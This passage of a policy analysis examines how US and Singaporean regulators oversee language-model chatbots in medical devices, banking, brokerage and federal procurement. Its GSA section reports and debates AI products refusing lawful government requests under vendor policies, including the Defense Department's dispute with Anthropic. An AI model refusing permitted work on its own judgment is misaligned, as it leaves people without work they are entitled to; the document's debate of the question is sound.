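The company would set its methods and pass marks in advance, as under the EU's rules. The people who grade the answers should be independent of both the company and the model's developer. Another language model may grade the answers if it is equally independent. That would make it affordable to test thousands of conversations, but the grading model could miss the same things as the model it assesses, so experts would still need to check a sample of its decisions.

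A model may have been trained on public test questions, so a high score could reflect memory instead of skill. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asked whether qualified third parties could keep sealed test sets. Sealed sets would address a weakness in China's tests, where companies can write the questions and train on them. The paper sets no pass mark, and Covington notes that it does not specify how much scrutiny to expect in each part of the grid.

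### From test cases to patients

A good score on written cases may not carry over to real members, who misspell words, omit details and sometimes ignore advice. The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks this. Innolitics describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation:** The insurer runs the chatbot on real messages from the past.
2. **Shadow deployment:** The chatbot answers live messages, but its replies are hidden from members and the staff treating them.
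3. **Standardised patients:** Trained actors describe symptoms to the chatbot.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** Clinicians judge its answers to real cases, sometimes without knowing which answers came from the chatbot.
5. **Prospective study:** The insurer enrols members and follows what happens to them, in some cases after assigning them at random to use the chatbot or not.

According to the paper, a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case. Old messages might be enough for the rash function, but for chest pain the insurer would probably have to go further down the list.

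Performance on rare events is hard to measure at this stage. If 2 percent of members have an emergency, a shadow deployment with 1,000 members will include about 20 emergencies. Even if the chatbot recognised all 20, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 percent. The insurer would need many more conversations, or a sample chosen to include more emergencies. The FDA has asked for advice on how to set sample sizes for such studies.

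The insurer must also decide what to compare the chatbot with. Wilson Sonsini lists several possibilities from the paper, including a panel of clinicians, typical clinical practice and the care a patient would otherwise receive. Suppose the chatbot recognises 90 percent of emergencies, an experienced nurse recognises 95 percent, and members on their own recognise 70 percent. The chatbot could be useful when no nurse is available, but harmful if the insurer used it to replace a nurse line.

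### UpDoc: free conversation, fixed treatment

The FDA has cleared at least one device that shows how a language model can fit into the existing regulatory system. Innolitics, a consultancy, reports that UpDoc (K253281) received 510(k) clearance on 23 December 2025. By its account, the model talks to the patient, but fixed rules determine the treatment and a clinician supervises.

Suppose a device with this design adjusted insulin doses. The patient answers the model's question about his morning blood sugar with "about one-forty". The model converts this to the number 140 for him to confirm. A protocol approved by his doctor then calculates the dose, and the model explains the result in plain language. A final check can compare the dose in the model's message with the calculated dose and block the message if they differ.

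This division makes the dangerous part of the product testable again. If the protocol accepted blood sugar readings from 40 to 400 and current doses from 0 to 80 units, both in whole numbers, a computer could check all 29,241 combinations. A fixed protocol should also be easier to compare with an older device, as the 510(k) route requires. The remaining risk is in passing values from the model to the protocol. If the model transcribes "one-fourteen" as 140, the protocol will correctly calculate a dose from the wrong number, so the insurer would have to test accents, background noise and corrections with particular care.

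The design works best for a narrow decision that clinicians have already reduced to rules. The insurer could let its model collect symptoms while a fixed triage protocol decided who should go to hospital. But members describe combinations of symptoms that no protocol covers, and the chatbot would have to pass these to a nurse. The insurer would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive, but an inspector could trace the decisions.

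MedTech Dive, a trade news outlet, reported after the August paper that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That seems to conflict with UpDoc's clearance, although a company can hold a clearance before it starts selling the device. Either way, there are very few precedents, and it is hard to predict from a single narrow one how the FDA would treat a chatbot that decides on its own whether chest pain is an emergency.

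### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors wanted the agency to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

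In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the grid in principle but said that companies and reviewers had no consistent basis for placing a product on it. It asked for objective criteria with worked examples, and agreed that the criteria should count both missed emergencies and needless referrals. It opposed any automatic link between the grid and a device's legal class. The FDA's paper makes no such link, and Covington points out that it doesn't explain how the two relate.

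The Chamber also warned that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around categories instead of risks. This is a practical concern for chatbots because a company can change how directive a reply sounds by editing one instruction. "Call an ambulance now" clearly directs action, while "Chest tightness can sometimes indicate a heart problem" might pass as information. The vaguer reply is worse for someone having a heart attack, but some companies would choose it if the rules required far more evidence for the direct one. Judging outputs by their substance should limit this, but only if reviewers read whole conversations.

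The Chamber's objection to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default is less persuasive here. The Chamber argued that the FDA should look at the path from output to clinical action, including any professional who reviews the output. That approach would support a lower risk rating for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment. But no professional reviews the answer when a member asks about chest pain at night, so the Chamber's test would also place that function high on the grid.

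### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept greater uncertainty before release if the company monitors the product more closely afterwards. Crowell & Moring say the company could repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift (a decline in performance as users, data or the underlying model change).

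Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before release captures one version of the product with one group of patients, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. This argument is strong for products that change every few months but weaker for rare, severe errors. If the chatbot that misses 10 emergencies in every 10,000 conversations handled 10,000 a week, clinicians who reviewed a random 100 of them each week would see a missed emergency about once every ten weeks. By then the chatbot would have missed about 100. The company could find more of them by reviewing mostly conversations that mention dangerous symptoms, but it would still learn about some failures from people who had already been harmed.

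Accepting less evidence before release in return for monitoring afterward therefore makes most sense where errors are frequent enough to detect and mild enough to correct, as with advice about rashes. For chest pain, monitoring is still necessary, but it is a poor substitute for evidence gathered before release.

The FDA may also lack the power to accept monitoring in place of evidence before release. Its paper leaves open whether the ideas fit within existing law, which requires reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the monitoring proposals might need new legal authority and that the agency has been reluctant to use monitoring this way.

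The FDA already goes further in a pilot called TEMPO, which it announced in December 2025. Participants can offer devices to patients without premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive, which gives AI voice therapy from the company Limbic as an example. The FDA expects participants to collect and share data on how their devices perform in use. The pilot could bring therapy to people who would otherwise wait months for it. But depression often improves without treatment, so if half of the users felt better after eight weeks, that alone would not show whether the device had helped.

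## Banking and securities supervision: hold the institution responsible

A bank that wrongly refuses someone a loan can't escape liability by blaming the loan officer or the company that supplied its software. Supporters of the supervisory approach would hold the bank responsible for its language model in the same way. They think supervisors should examine whether the bank's controls work but let the bank design them, because it knows its customers and systems best.

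Banking suits this approach better than most industries. Federal law requires an on-site examination of most US banks at least every 12 or 18 months, and examiners can read internal records, question staff and check at the next visit whether the bank fixed a problem. Banks also use language models for very different purposes, so a single rule for all of them would probably be too strict for a tool that drafts internal memos and too lax for one that can move customers' money. The weakness of this approach is that a bank may not know what its supervisor will accept until an examiner objects.

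### SR 11-7: validate, challenge, monitor

US banks had used statistical models for decades before chatbots arrived. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on such models. Bankers know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017.

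Under SR 11-7, a bank's model, such as one that predicts loan defaults, was validated by people who had not built it. They checked its data, assumptions and results. They also had to provide "effective challenge", which required enough expertise to find faults and enough standing to get them corrected. The bank then monitored the model in use. If the model predicted 300 defaults among 10,000 new borrowers and 500 defaulted, the bank had to find out why and perhaps rebuild the model. The guidance also called for a review of each model at least once a year.

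Much of this validation is harder with a language model. A credit model's prediction can be checked against whether the loan is repaid, but no later event shows whether an explanation of overdraft fees was right, so someone has to judge it. Validators also can't inspect a rented model's design if the developer keeps it secret. They can still test the product's replies and challenge the decision to use it for a particular task.

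### SR 26-2 and the gap it leaves

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps validation, effective challenge and monitoring but gives banks more freedom in how they do them. It does not specify an annual review. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limits and considers controls such as restricting its use. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

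SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin accompanying the guidance, announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of both.

A bank that uses a chatbot must still obey consumer protection and lending law and operate in a safe and sound manner. SR 26-2 says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they may act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

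The exclusion can divide a single product. A conventional model that scores loan applications is within SR 26-2, while the language model that discusses the result with customers is not. A filter that uses an ordinary statistical classifier to estimate the probability that a reply is harmful would probably count as a model, but a keyword list would not, because the guidance excludes simple fixed rules. A bank that followed only the text of the guidance could therefore validate its filter thoroughly and never test the language model whose replies the filter screens. Testing them together would make more sense, since a customer sees only the combined result.

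### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence, so the term covers ordinary bank chatbots. The framework mainly addresses generative and agentic systems, and its sixteen components range from privacy to internal audit. The OCC says that it prepared the text with the help of the technology and that a human approved it.

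**Risk tiers.** The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify a use by those consequences, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists further factors, including how sensitive the data is, whether the bank can reverse a decision and how well it can explain the result.

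The framework's own tiers are illustrative. The table applies its factors to four possible uses, and the rankings are only an example.

| Use | Possible risk | Reason | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts minutes of internal meetings | Low | Staff can correct a mistake before it matters | The author checks the draft |
| Explains account fees to customers | Medium | A wrong answer can cost a customer money, but the bank can refund it | Approved sources and checks on a sample of replies |
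| Discusses a refused loan | High | A false reason may break the law and mislead the applicant | Reasons taken only from the decision record |
| Sends payments on its own | High | The bank may be unable to recover the money | Payment limits and human approval above a set amount |

**Human controls.** The framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can intervene. The choice depends partly on volume. If a chatbot sends 20,000 replies a day and each review takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 83 people working eight-hour days. The bank could require approval only for large payments and have a smaller team monitor the conversations. That team would need to be able to stop the chatbot in time, which it couldn't do if it only saw a report the next morning.

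**Testing and monitoring.** The scope, strictness and frequency of a bank's testing, and the independence of its testers, may depend on how important the use is. Before release and after a material change, the bank may also document the system's purpose, the data it can reach, the actions it can take and when a human should review or suspend it. Those limits can become instructions, access permissions and fixed rules in the product.

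Monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, a chatbot that answers 99.9 percent of questions correctly might still reveal another customer's balance once in 50,000 conversations. The bank would discover the leak only if it tested for such leaks or logged which account each reply drew on.

**Audit.** The OCC groups testing, documentation, supplier checks, internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", meaning evidence that controls continue to work. The team that runs the loan chatbot might keep the test results, while internal auditors confirm that the tests took place. The auditors might also compare the chatbot's answers in a sample of conversations with the bank's records, because they could not learn from the policy alone whether the chatbot followed it.

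The framework sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Morrison Foerster still considers it a useful indication of what examiners may look at. A bank that cannot answer an examiner's question has not violated the framework, but that could point to an unsafe practice or a breach of another rule.

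### The state examiners' playbook

State regulators had moved first, in September 2026, when their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks. Many of these banks are far below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, so the playbook may be more practical for them.

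PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) noted that the playbook covers generative AI, which the federal agencies had not yet addressed. State regulators also oversee many nonbank lenders and payment companies. PYMNTS's *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight* (2026) described the effort as defining oversight at both banks and financial technology companies.

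| Document | Language models | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (2011, now withdrawn) | Written before chatbots used them | Principles for validating, challenging and monitoring models |
| SR 26-2 (April 2026) | Excluded | The same principles, applied more flexibly |
| State playbook (September 2026) | Included | Questions, documents and risk tiers for state examiners |
| OCC framework (November 2026) | Its main subject | Sixteen components and illustrative risk tiers for OCC examiners |

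A small bank can probably prepare more easily for a list of questions and documents than for sixteen components full of "may" and "could". But it might assemble the documents without improving its chatbot. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) describes two Treasury Department publications for financial firms, an AI glossary and a risk management framework, which are the first of six planned resources.

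### Why a lender must give specific reasons

The rules on how banks treat customers are much stricter than the guidance on managing models, and they apply whatever technology a bank uses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must usually notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It may not simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

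Specific reasons for a refusal help an applicant correct an error, improve her finances or recognise possible discrimination. A plausible but false reason can mislead her. If a chatbot tells her she has not been in her job long enough when the real problem is her debt, she may wait a year to reapply and be refused again.

These rules can apply before anyone submits an application. Suppose a customer tells the chatbot her income and debts and asks whether she could borrow $15,000. If the bank evaluates that information, decides against her and tells her so, her question counts as an application under the commentary, and the bank must send a notice. The bank therefore needs to keep the chatbot from informally turning customers down. The chatbot could instead describe the general requirements and offer her an application form.

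### A chatbot explains a refused loan

Suppose she applies and the bank refuses. The bank uses a scorecard that awards points for four factors and requires a total of 380. The commentary allows the bank to find its principal reasons by comparing her points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. In this example, the bank uses the second group.

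| Factor | Her points | Average among those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with income | 40 | 95 | 55 |
| Recent missed payments | 70 | 110 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 85 | 100 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 90 | 85 | None |
| **Total** | **285** | **390** | |

Her debt and her missed payments account for most of the gap. A language model given only her application might cite her time in the job, because lenders often do, but she scored above average on it. The bank must therefore take the reasons from the record of its decision and may use the model only to explain them.

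| What she asks | Where the answer must come from | What the language model can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Why did you refuse my loan?" | The reasons stored with the decision | Put them in plain language without adding or omitting any |
| "Which credit score did you use?" | The stored score and its date | Repeat them and explain what the score measures |
| "What counts as debt?" | The bank's approved definition | Explain it and give examples |
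| "Would I pass if I paid off my card?" | A new calculation by the decision system, or a loan officer | Explain how to get an answer, but not guess |
| "Did you refuse me because of my age?" | The decision record and a trained member of staff | Give the recorded reasons and open a complaint |

The fourth question is easy to get wrong. If paying off the card raised her debt points from 40 to the average of 95, her total would be 340, still 40 points short. A helpful-sounding "yes" could lead her to spend her savings on the card and be refused anyway. The fifth needs a person because the recorded reasons alone can't rule out discrimination.

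The bank would first verify her identity and then fetch the reasons it stored on the day of the decision. It should not recalculate them, because it may have changed the scorecard since. An output filter could compare each reason in the model's draft with the stored ones and replace the draft with approved wording if they differ. The filter would catch "you haven't been in your job long enough", but it might miss "lenders like to see stability". The safest design displays the reasons as fixed text and lets the model answer follow-up questions about them. The risky part of the product is then easy to test, as with UpDoc's fixed treatment protocol.

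The bank should also log the decision record, the model version and the reply so an examiner can check whether they agree. Regulation B does not prohibit the chatbot from answering every question with "please see your letter", but that answer would be useless to someone who did not understand the letter.

The same rule makes it risky to let a language model decide who gets credit because, as with suggestions to doctors, the model's explanation of a refusal might not reflect what caused the refusal. The problem is milder with other complex systems. A bank can estimate how much each factor contributed to a machine-learning score, though two methods may rank the factors differently. With a scorecard, the bank can read the contributions directly.

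### What a broker's chatbot may say

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers. It requires their communications with the public to be fair and balanced. In 2024 it told them that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

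Suppose a customer asks a broker's chatbot whether a bond fund is a good place for her savings. A filter can easily block "you're guaranteed 6 percent". "The fund has paid about 6 percent a year and suits many cautious savers" is harder to catch, because every word may be true and the filter has to detect that the reply doesn't mention the fund can lose value. The firm could require an approved statement of the main risks whenever a reply mentions a product's returns, and test whether that statement appears close enough to the claim for customers to notice it.

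If a firm's chatbot tells a customer to buy a fund, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires the firm to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest. A firm that does not want its chatbot to give such advice can instruct it to describe products without recommending any, and to refer requests for advice to a registered representative.

FINRA's supervision rules affect how much freedom the model has over its wording. A qualified supervisor must generally approve written messages before use if they reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages that reach fewer investors count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise and review under written procedures but need not always approve in advance. A standard answer that the chatbot gives to hundreds of customers would normally need prior approval, but the firm could approve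 the text once. Approved text is easier to supervise, though it will not fit every question. A new reply for each customer looks more like correspondence, and the firm would have to decide which replies to review.

An SEC rule generally requires brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, and electronic records must be unalterable or carry an audit trail of changes. A broker therefore has to store the replies its chatbot sent. Saving only the instructions and the model's name would not be enough, because the same question can produce a different reply the next day. The broker would also be wise to record the model version and sources used for each reply, so that a supervisor who finds a misleading reply can look for others like it.

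### Singapore includes generative AI

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks, insurers and securities firms, has taken a similar approach with clearer expectations. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines for all financial institutions on managing AI risk, including the risk from generative AI and AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate them by potential impact, complexity and how heavily it relies on them. Higher-rated uses would need stronger controls.

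Under the proposal, a Singaporean bank could still choose its own filters and thresholds, but it would know that the supervisor expected it to inventory and rate every use. Departing from such guidelines is not an offence in Singapore, but it can affect how the authority rates an institution's risk. The US agencies, by contrast, have excluded generative AI from SR 26-2 and addressed the OCC's framework to examiners instead of banks.

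### Do banks need more detailed rules?

Critics complain that flexible guidance leaves banks to guess. An article in American Banker argued that SR 26-2 leaves open who governs AI agents, and questioned whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each one. If two banks tested the same chatbot and found that it misstated a fee once in every 500 replies, one might release it and the other cancel it, and no federal guidance establishes which decision would be right. Large banks can pay validators and lawyers to reduce the uncertainty, but a small bank may just accept its supplier's assurances or decline to use the chatbot.

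Defenders reply that detailed rules would soon be out of date. A rule written in early 2023 would probably have covered chatbots that produced text and overlooked agents that make payments. SR 11-7 lasted 15 years partly because it described good practice without prescribing techniques, and the OCC expects to update its new framework regularly. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. Another article in American Banker advises banks to "build your program around the risk, not the footnote", referring to the footnote in SR 26-2 that excludes generative AI.

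The defenders are right about technical methods, since a required test or filter design could be obsolete within a year. But specific rules can last if they describe what a bank owes its customers. In 1976 Congress gave applicants who were refused credit a right to specific reasons, and 50 years later that right is still clear enough to design a chatbot around. Supervisors could require banks to assign a named person to each customer-facing system and record which version produced each reply, without requiring any particular technology.

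Flexible guidance also depends on examiners who are willing to press a bank. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the regulators said this would shift attention away from concerns about process and documentation. That may spare banks some pointless paperwork. However, most of the evidence about a chatbot's safeguards consists of test reports, version records and logs, where weaknesses may appear long before any financial loss.

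The Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap the new limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The concern is greatest for harms that are serious for customers but small for the bank. A chatbot that gave 300 applicants the wrong reason for a refusal would hardly affect a large bank's finances, so examiners might not prioritize it. The applicants could sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which allows punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, but they would first have to discover that the reason was wrong.

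## US government purchasing: limit the vendor's right to refuse

Most of the rules described so far push companies to add safeguards, but the US federal government, as a buyer, has tried to remove some. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for other federal agencies, drafted a clause to stop AI products from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies.

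Supporters of this approach argue that an elected government, bound by law, should decide how it uses its tools. Suppose a customs analyst writing inspection rules asks a chatbot how smugglers hide fentanyl in parcels. If the vendor's policy forbids the subject, a private company has blocked lawful public work. Courts and Congress can review what her agency does, and voters can replace the politicians who direct it, but none of them has any say over the vendor's policy, which the company can rewrite overnight for commercial reasons. If a few companies supply most agencies, one such change could stop the same work across the government.

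Vendors have an equally serious argument for keeping a right to refuse. A model may do a lawful task badly, and the vendor usually knows more about that than the buyer. For example, an agency might lawfully screen a million people's messages for threats, but a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would put about 10,000 innocent people under suspicion. A crane's maker can set a load limit without taking away the buyer's authority over the building site. Some uses are also lawful only because legislators never expected software to make them cheap. If a vendor refuses a use, the government can buy from another vendor.

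The government has a good claim to overrule a vendor's opinion about which lawful purposes are acceptable. But if a vendor warns that a model is unreliable, the model is just as likely to fail after the government overrules the warning.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government then ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology.

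Anthropic gave different reasons for the two exceptions. On weapons, it argued mainly that current models were not reliable enough to operate without human control. That is a limit on what the product can safely do, like the crane maker's load limit. On surveillance, it argued that the law had not caught up with what AI could do. That is a policy judgement, and the Department could reply that Congress should make it.

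*GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the legal battle was still going on in late October 2026 and that GSA had just negotiated a 40 percent discount on Claude for federal agencies, with no minimum purchase. The order evidently did not end civilian agencies' use of Claude, and Anthropic's restrictions have not stopped those agencies from buying it.

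### What the March wording would have changed

GSA released its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, soon after the break with Anthropic. It would have given the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies". However, the vendor would not have had to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

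The wording would therefore have affected some safeguards much more than others.

| Safeguard | Probable effect of the March wording |
|---|---|
| Usage policy in the vendor's contract | The clause would have overridden it |
| Cutting off an agency that breaks the policy | The vendor could not have revoked the licence during the contract |
| Filters on questions and replies | The vendor would have had to switch off or loosen those that enforced its own policy |
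| Written instructions to decline a subject | The vendor would have had to remove them |
| Refusals learned in training | These might have stayed |

Suppose customs analysts ask 100 lawful questions. The filter blocks 12, the instructions make the model decline 6 more, and its training makes it decline another 5. Removing the filter and the instructions could leave more than 5 of the 23 refusals, because the model's training might also make it decline some of the other 18.

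The draft's effect is least certain for refusals the model learned in training. The draft banned refusals based on the vendor's policies, however they were produced, and the only remedy it ruled out was retraining. An agency could therefore have argued that the vendor still had to try another remedy, such as an instruction telling the model that customs staff may discuss smuggling.

The draft did not define "discretionary" either. It would have allowed a refusal to produce child sexual abuse material, because that refusal follows from criminal law. It is less clear whether it would have allowed a refusal to estimate a drug dose on the grounds that the model often gets doses wrong. The draft also required vendors to report changes that weakened "safety guardrails", so GSA evidently valued some of them, but the draft did not explain how to distinguish those guardrails from the refusals it prohibited.

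The exemption for retraining was practical because retraining a large model for one customer is expensive. But it gave vendors a reason to train their restrictions into the model, where they would be hardest for an agency to inspect or change.

### The June draft and the final clause

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the draft dropped both the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. The government could use the model only for the work defined in the contract, and only with the commercially available features needed for that work. Under those terms, the customs agency would get the chatbot as the vendor sells it, including its refusals. If the agency's analysts need answers about smuggling, it should write that requirement into the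 order and test the product before signing. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower licence.

GSA issued a final clause on 28 September as a "class deviation", which changes purchasing policy before formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature, including document tools, but generally not when a contractor uses AI only internally. The clause would apply if a federal agency bought the insurer's symptom chatbot through GSA.

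Will's account of the changes does not mention the ban on refusals returning. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and terms of service. But if the clause no longer bans refusals, a policy of declining certain subjects does not conflict with it merely because an agency dislikes the result. The government's simpler remedy is to stop using the product, which the final clause allows at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

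### Truthful and neutral answers

The clause also has to carry out a July 2025 executive order that lets agencies buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The March draft contained two of these principles. A system must be truthful when users ask for facts, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". In December 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget added documentation and disclosure duties for vendors, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

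GSA changed the strength of the duty twice.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows the principles | Ensure that it follows them | Make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Cost of removing the product if the government ends the contract for cause | The vendor pays reasonable costs, with no cap | The contracting officer sets a cap | The vendor pays at most 25 percent of the affected order |

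The June draft applied the neutrality duty to training data and fine-tuning as well as instructions and retrieved sources, so it covered parts of the product that the March ban on refusals had largely left alone. Refusals could still cause problems under this duty, because a tester would probably see bias in a chatbot that writes a speech in favour of a tax cut but declines to write one against it. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to check how their products handle politically sensitive questions, and to record cases in which a commercial model declined relevant government work.

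Vendors must also supply evidence on request. The March draft asked for existing documents that covered:

- how the system makes decisions;
- the model's system card, a developer's account of its tests and limits, or an equivalent;
- the methods used to detect breaches of the principles;
- known biases, limitations and performance figures.

The June draft let vendors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that the final clause drops the list of principles, but vendors must still provide documentation and testing methods tied to those principles.

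The government may also run its own tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". The June draft would have required it to reveal its methods only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against the vendor. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) asked GSA to disclose its benchmarks when it signs a contract and to allow time to fix failures. BSA, a software industry group, wanted widely available tests instead of secret government ones. Secret questions have the same advantage as the sealed test sets the FDA has asked about, but vendors need to know what counts as a failure. GSA could publish its scoring rules with some sample questions and keep the other questions sealed.

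Scoring rules for "ideological content" would be hard to write. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the phrase "could mean very different things to different people". An official might use the phrase to reject a vendor whose model gave an accurate but unwelcome answer about climate change. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the final wording left some room for such political use, but less than earlier drafts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, was relieved that most references to the principles were gone. She said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. GSA cannot remove the requirement altogether, because the executive order still binds agencies.

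### Protecting data and reporting incidents

The data duties changed much less between March and June. The government owns what its staff type and what the model returns. The vendor may not use this data to improve its models or guide its sales. It must limit human access to the data, keep it logically separate from other customers' data, and delete it when the contract ends. PilieroMazza (2026), a law firm, explains that vendors could meet the separation duty by complying with FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services.

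These duties make some safeguards harder to improve. If the customs chatbot's filter wrongly blocks 12 questions, the vendor probably can't retrain the filter on them, because the filter is itself a model. The vendor would have to write similar questions instead. The limits on human access also restrict vendors that read conversations to look for misuse, so the agency may have to do more of that itself. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, objected in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that a company building on a rented model cannot stop the developer's staff from reviewing content.

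The June draft also kept these deadlines:

| Event | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| A confirmed or suspected security incident | Notify the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, send daily updates, and preserve logs for 90 days |
| A planned material change, such as replacing the model | Give at least 30 days' notice |
| A change that may increase bias, reduce truthfulness or raise safety concerns | Give notice within seven days of identifying it, or as soon as practicable in an emergency |

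The incident duty covers information security, so the vendor would have to report a fault that exposed the analysts' questions to another customer within 72 hours, but would not normally have to report a wrong answer about smuggling. The draft also let the agency try a successor model before losing the old one, for 30 days if the new version was major and 15 if it was minor. The agency could use that time to repeat its tests.

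The final clause keeps a seven-day notice deadline for changes that materially weaken guardrails or degrade performance. Loosening a filter could require notice because it weakens a guardrail, and making one much stricter could require notice because blocking lawful questions degrades performance. The clause also protects records that reveal how the government works, alone or in combination. For example, a count of questions by subject might be protected if it showed that customs officers had suddenly become interested in one port.

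### One model for customers under opposite rules

A vendor may sell the same model to a customs agency that wants fewer refusals and to a companion app in California that must prevent certain replies to children. It can give each customer different filters and instructions, but anything it trains into the model affects both unless it trains and tests a second version. Restrictions that customers disagree about are therefore easier to manage outside the model, and training is better suited to restrictions that nearly all customers want. However, if the vendor can switch off a filter for the customs agency, it may also switch it off for the companion app by mistake.

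According to Pullin and colleagues, the June draft required contractors to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, any modification or configuration made to comply with "non-US federal government" rules. A filter built for the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images would qualify. The phrase could also cover a filter built for California, since state law is not federal law. BSA asked GSA to drop the requirement or limit it to material changes to the standard product made at a non-US government's request. A vendor that fears losing a sale might build a separate government version, which would need its own tests and records, even though the disclosure requirement would not force it to remove anything.

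A separate version of the model would not have resolved the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, because the two sides disagreed about which uses the company would allow. Anthropic could have supplied a model that answered every military question and still refused to let the Department use it in fully autonomous weapons.

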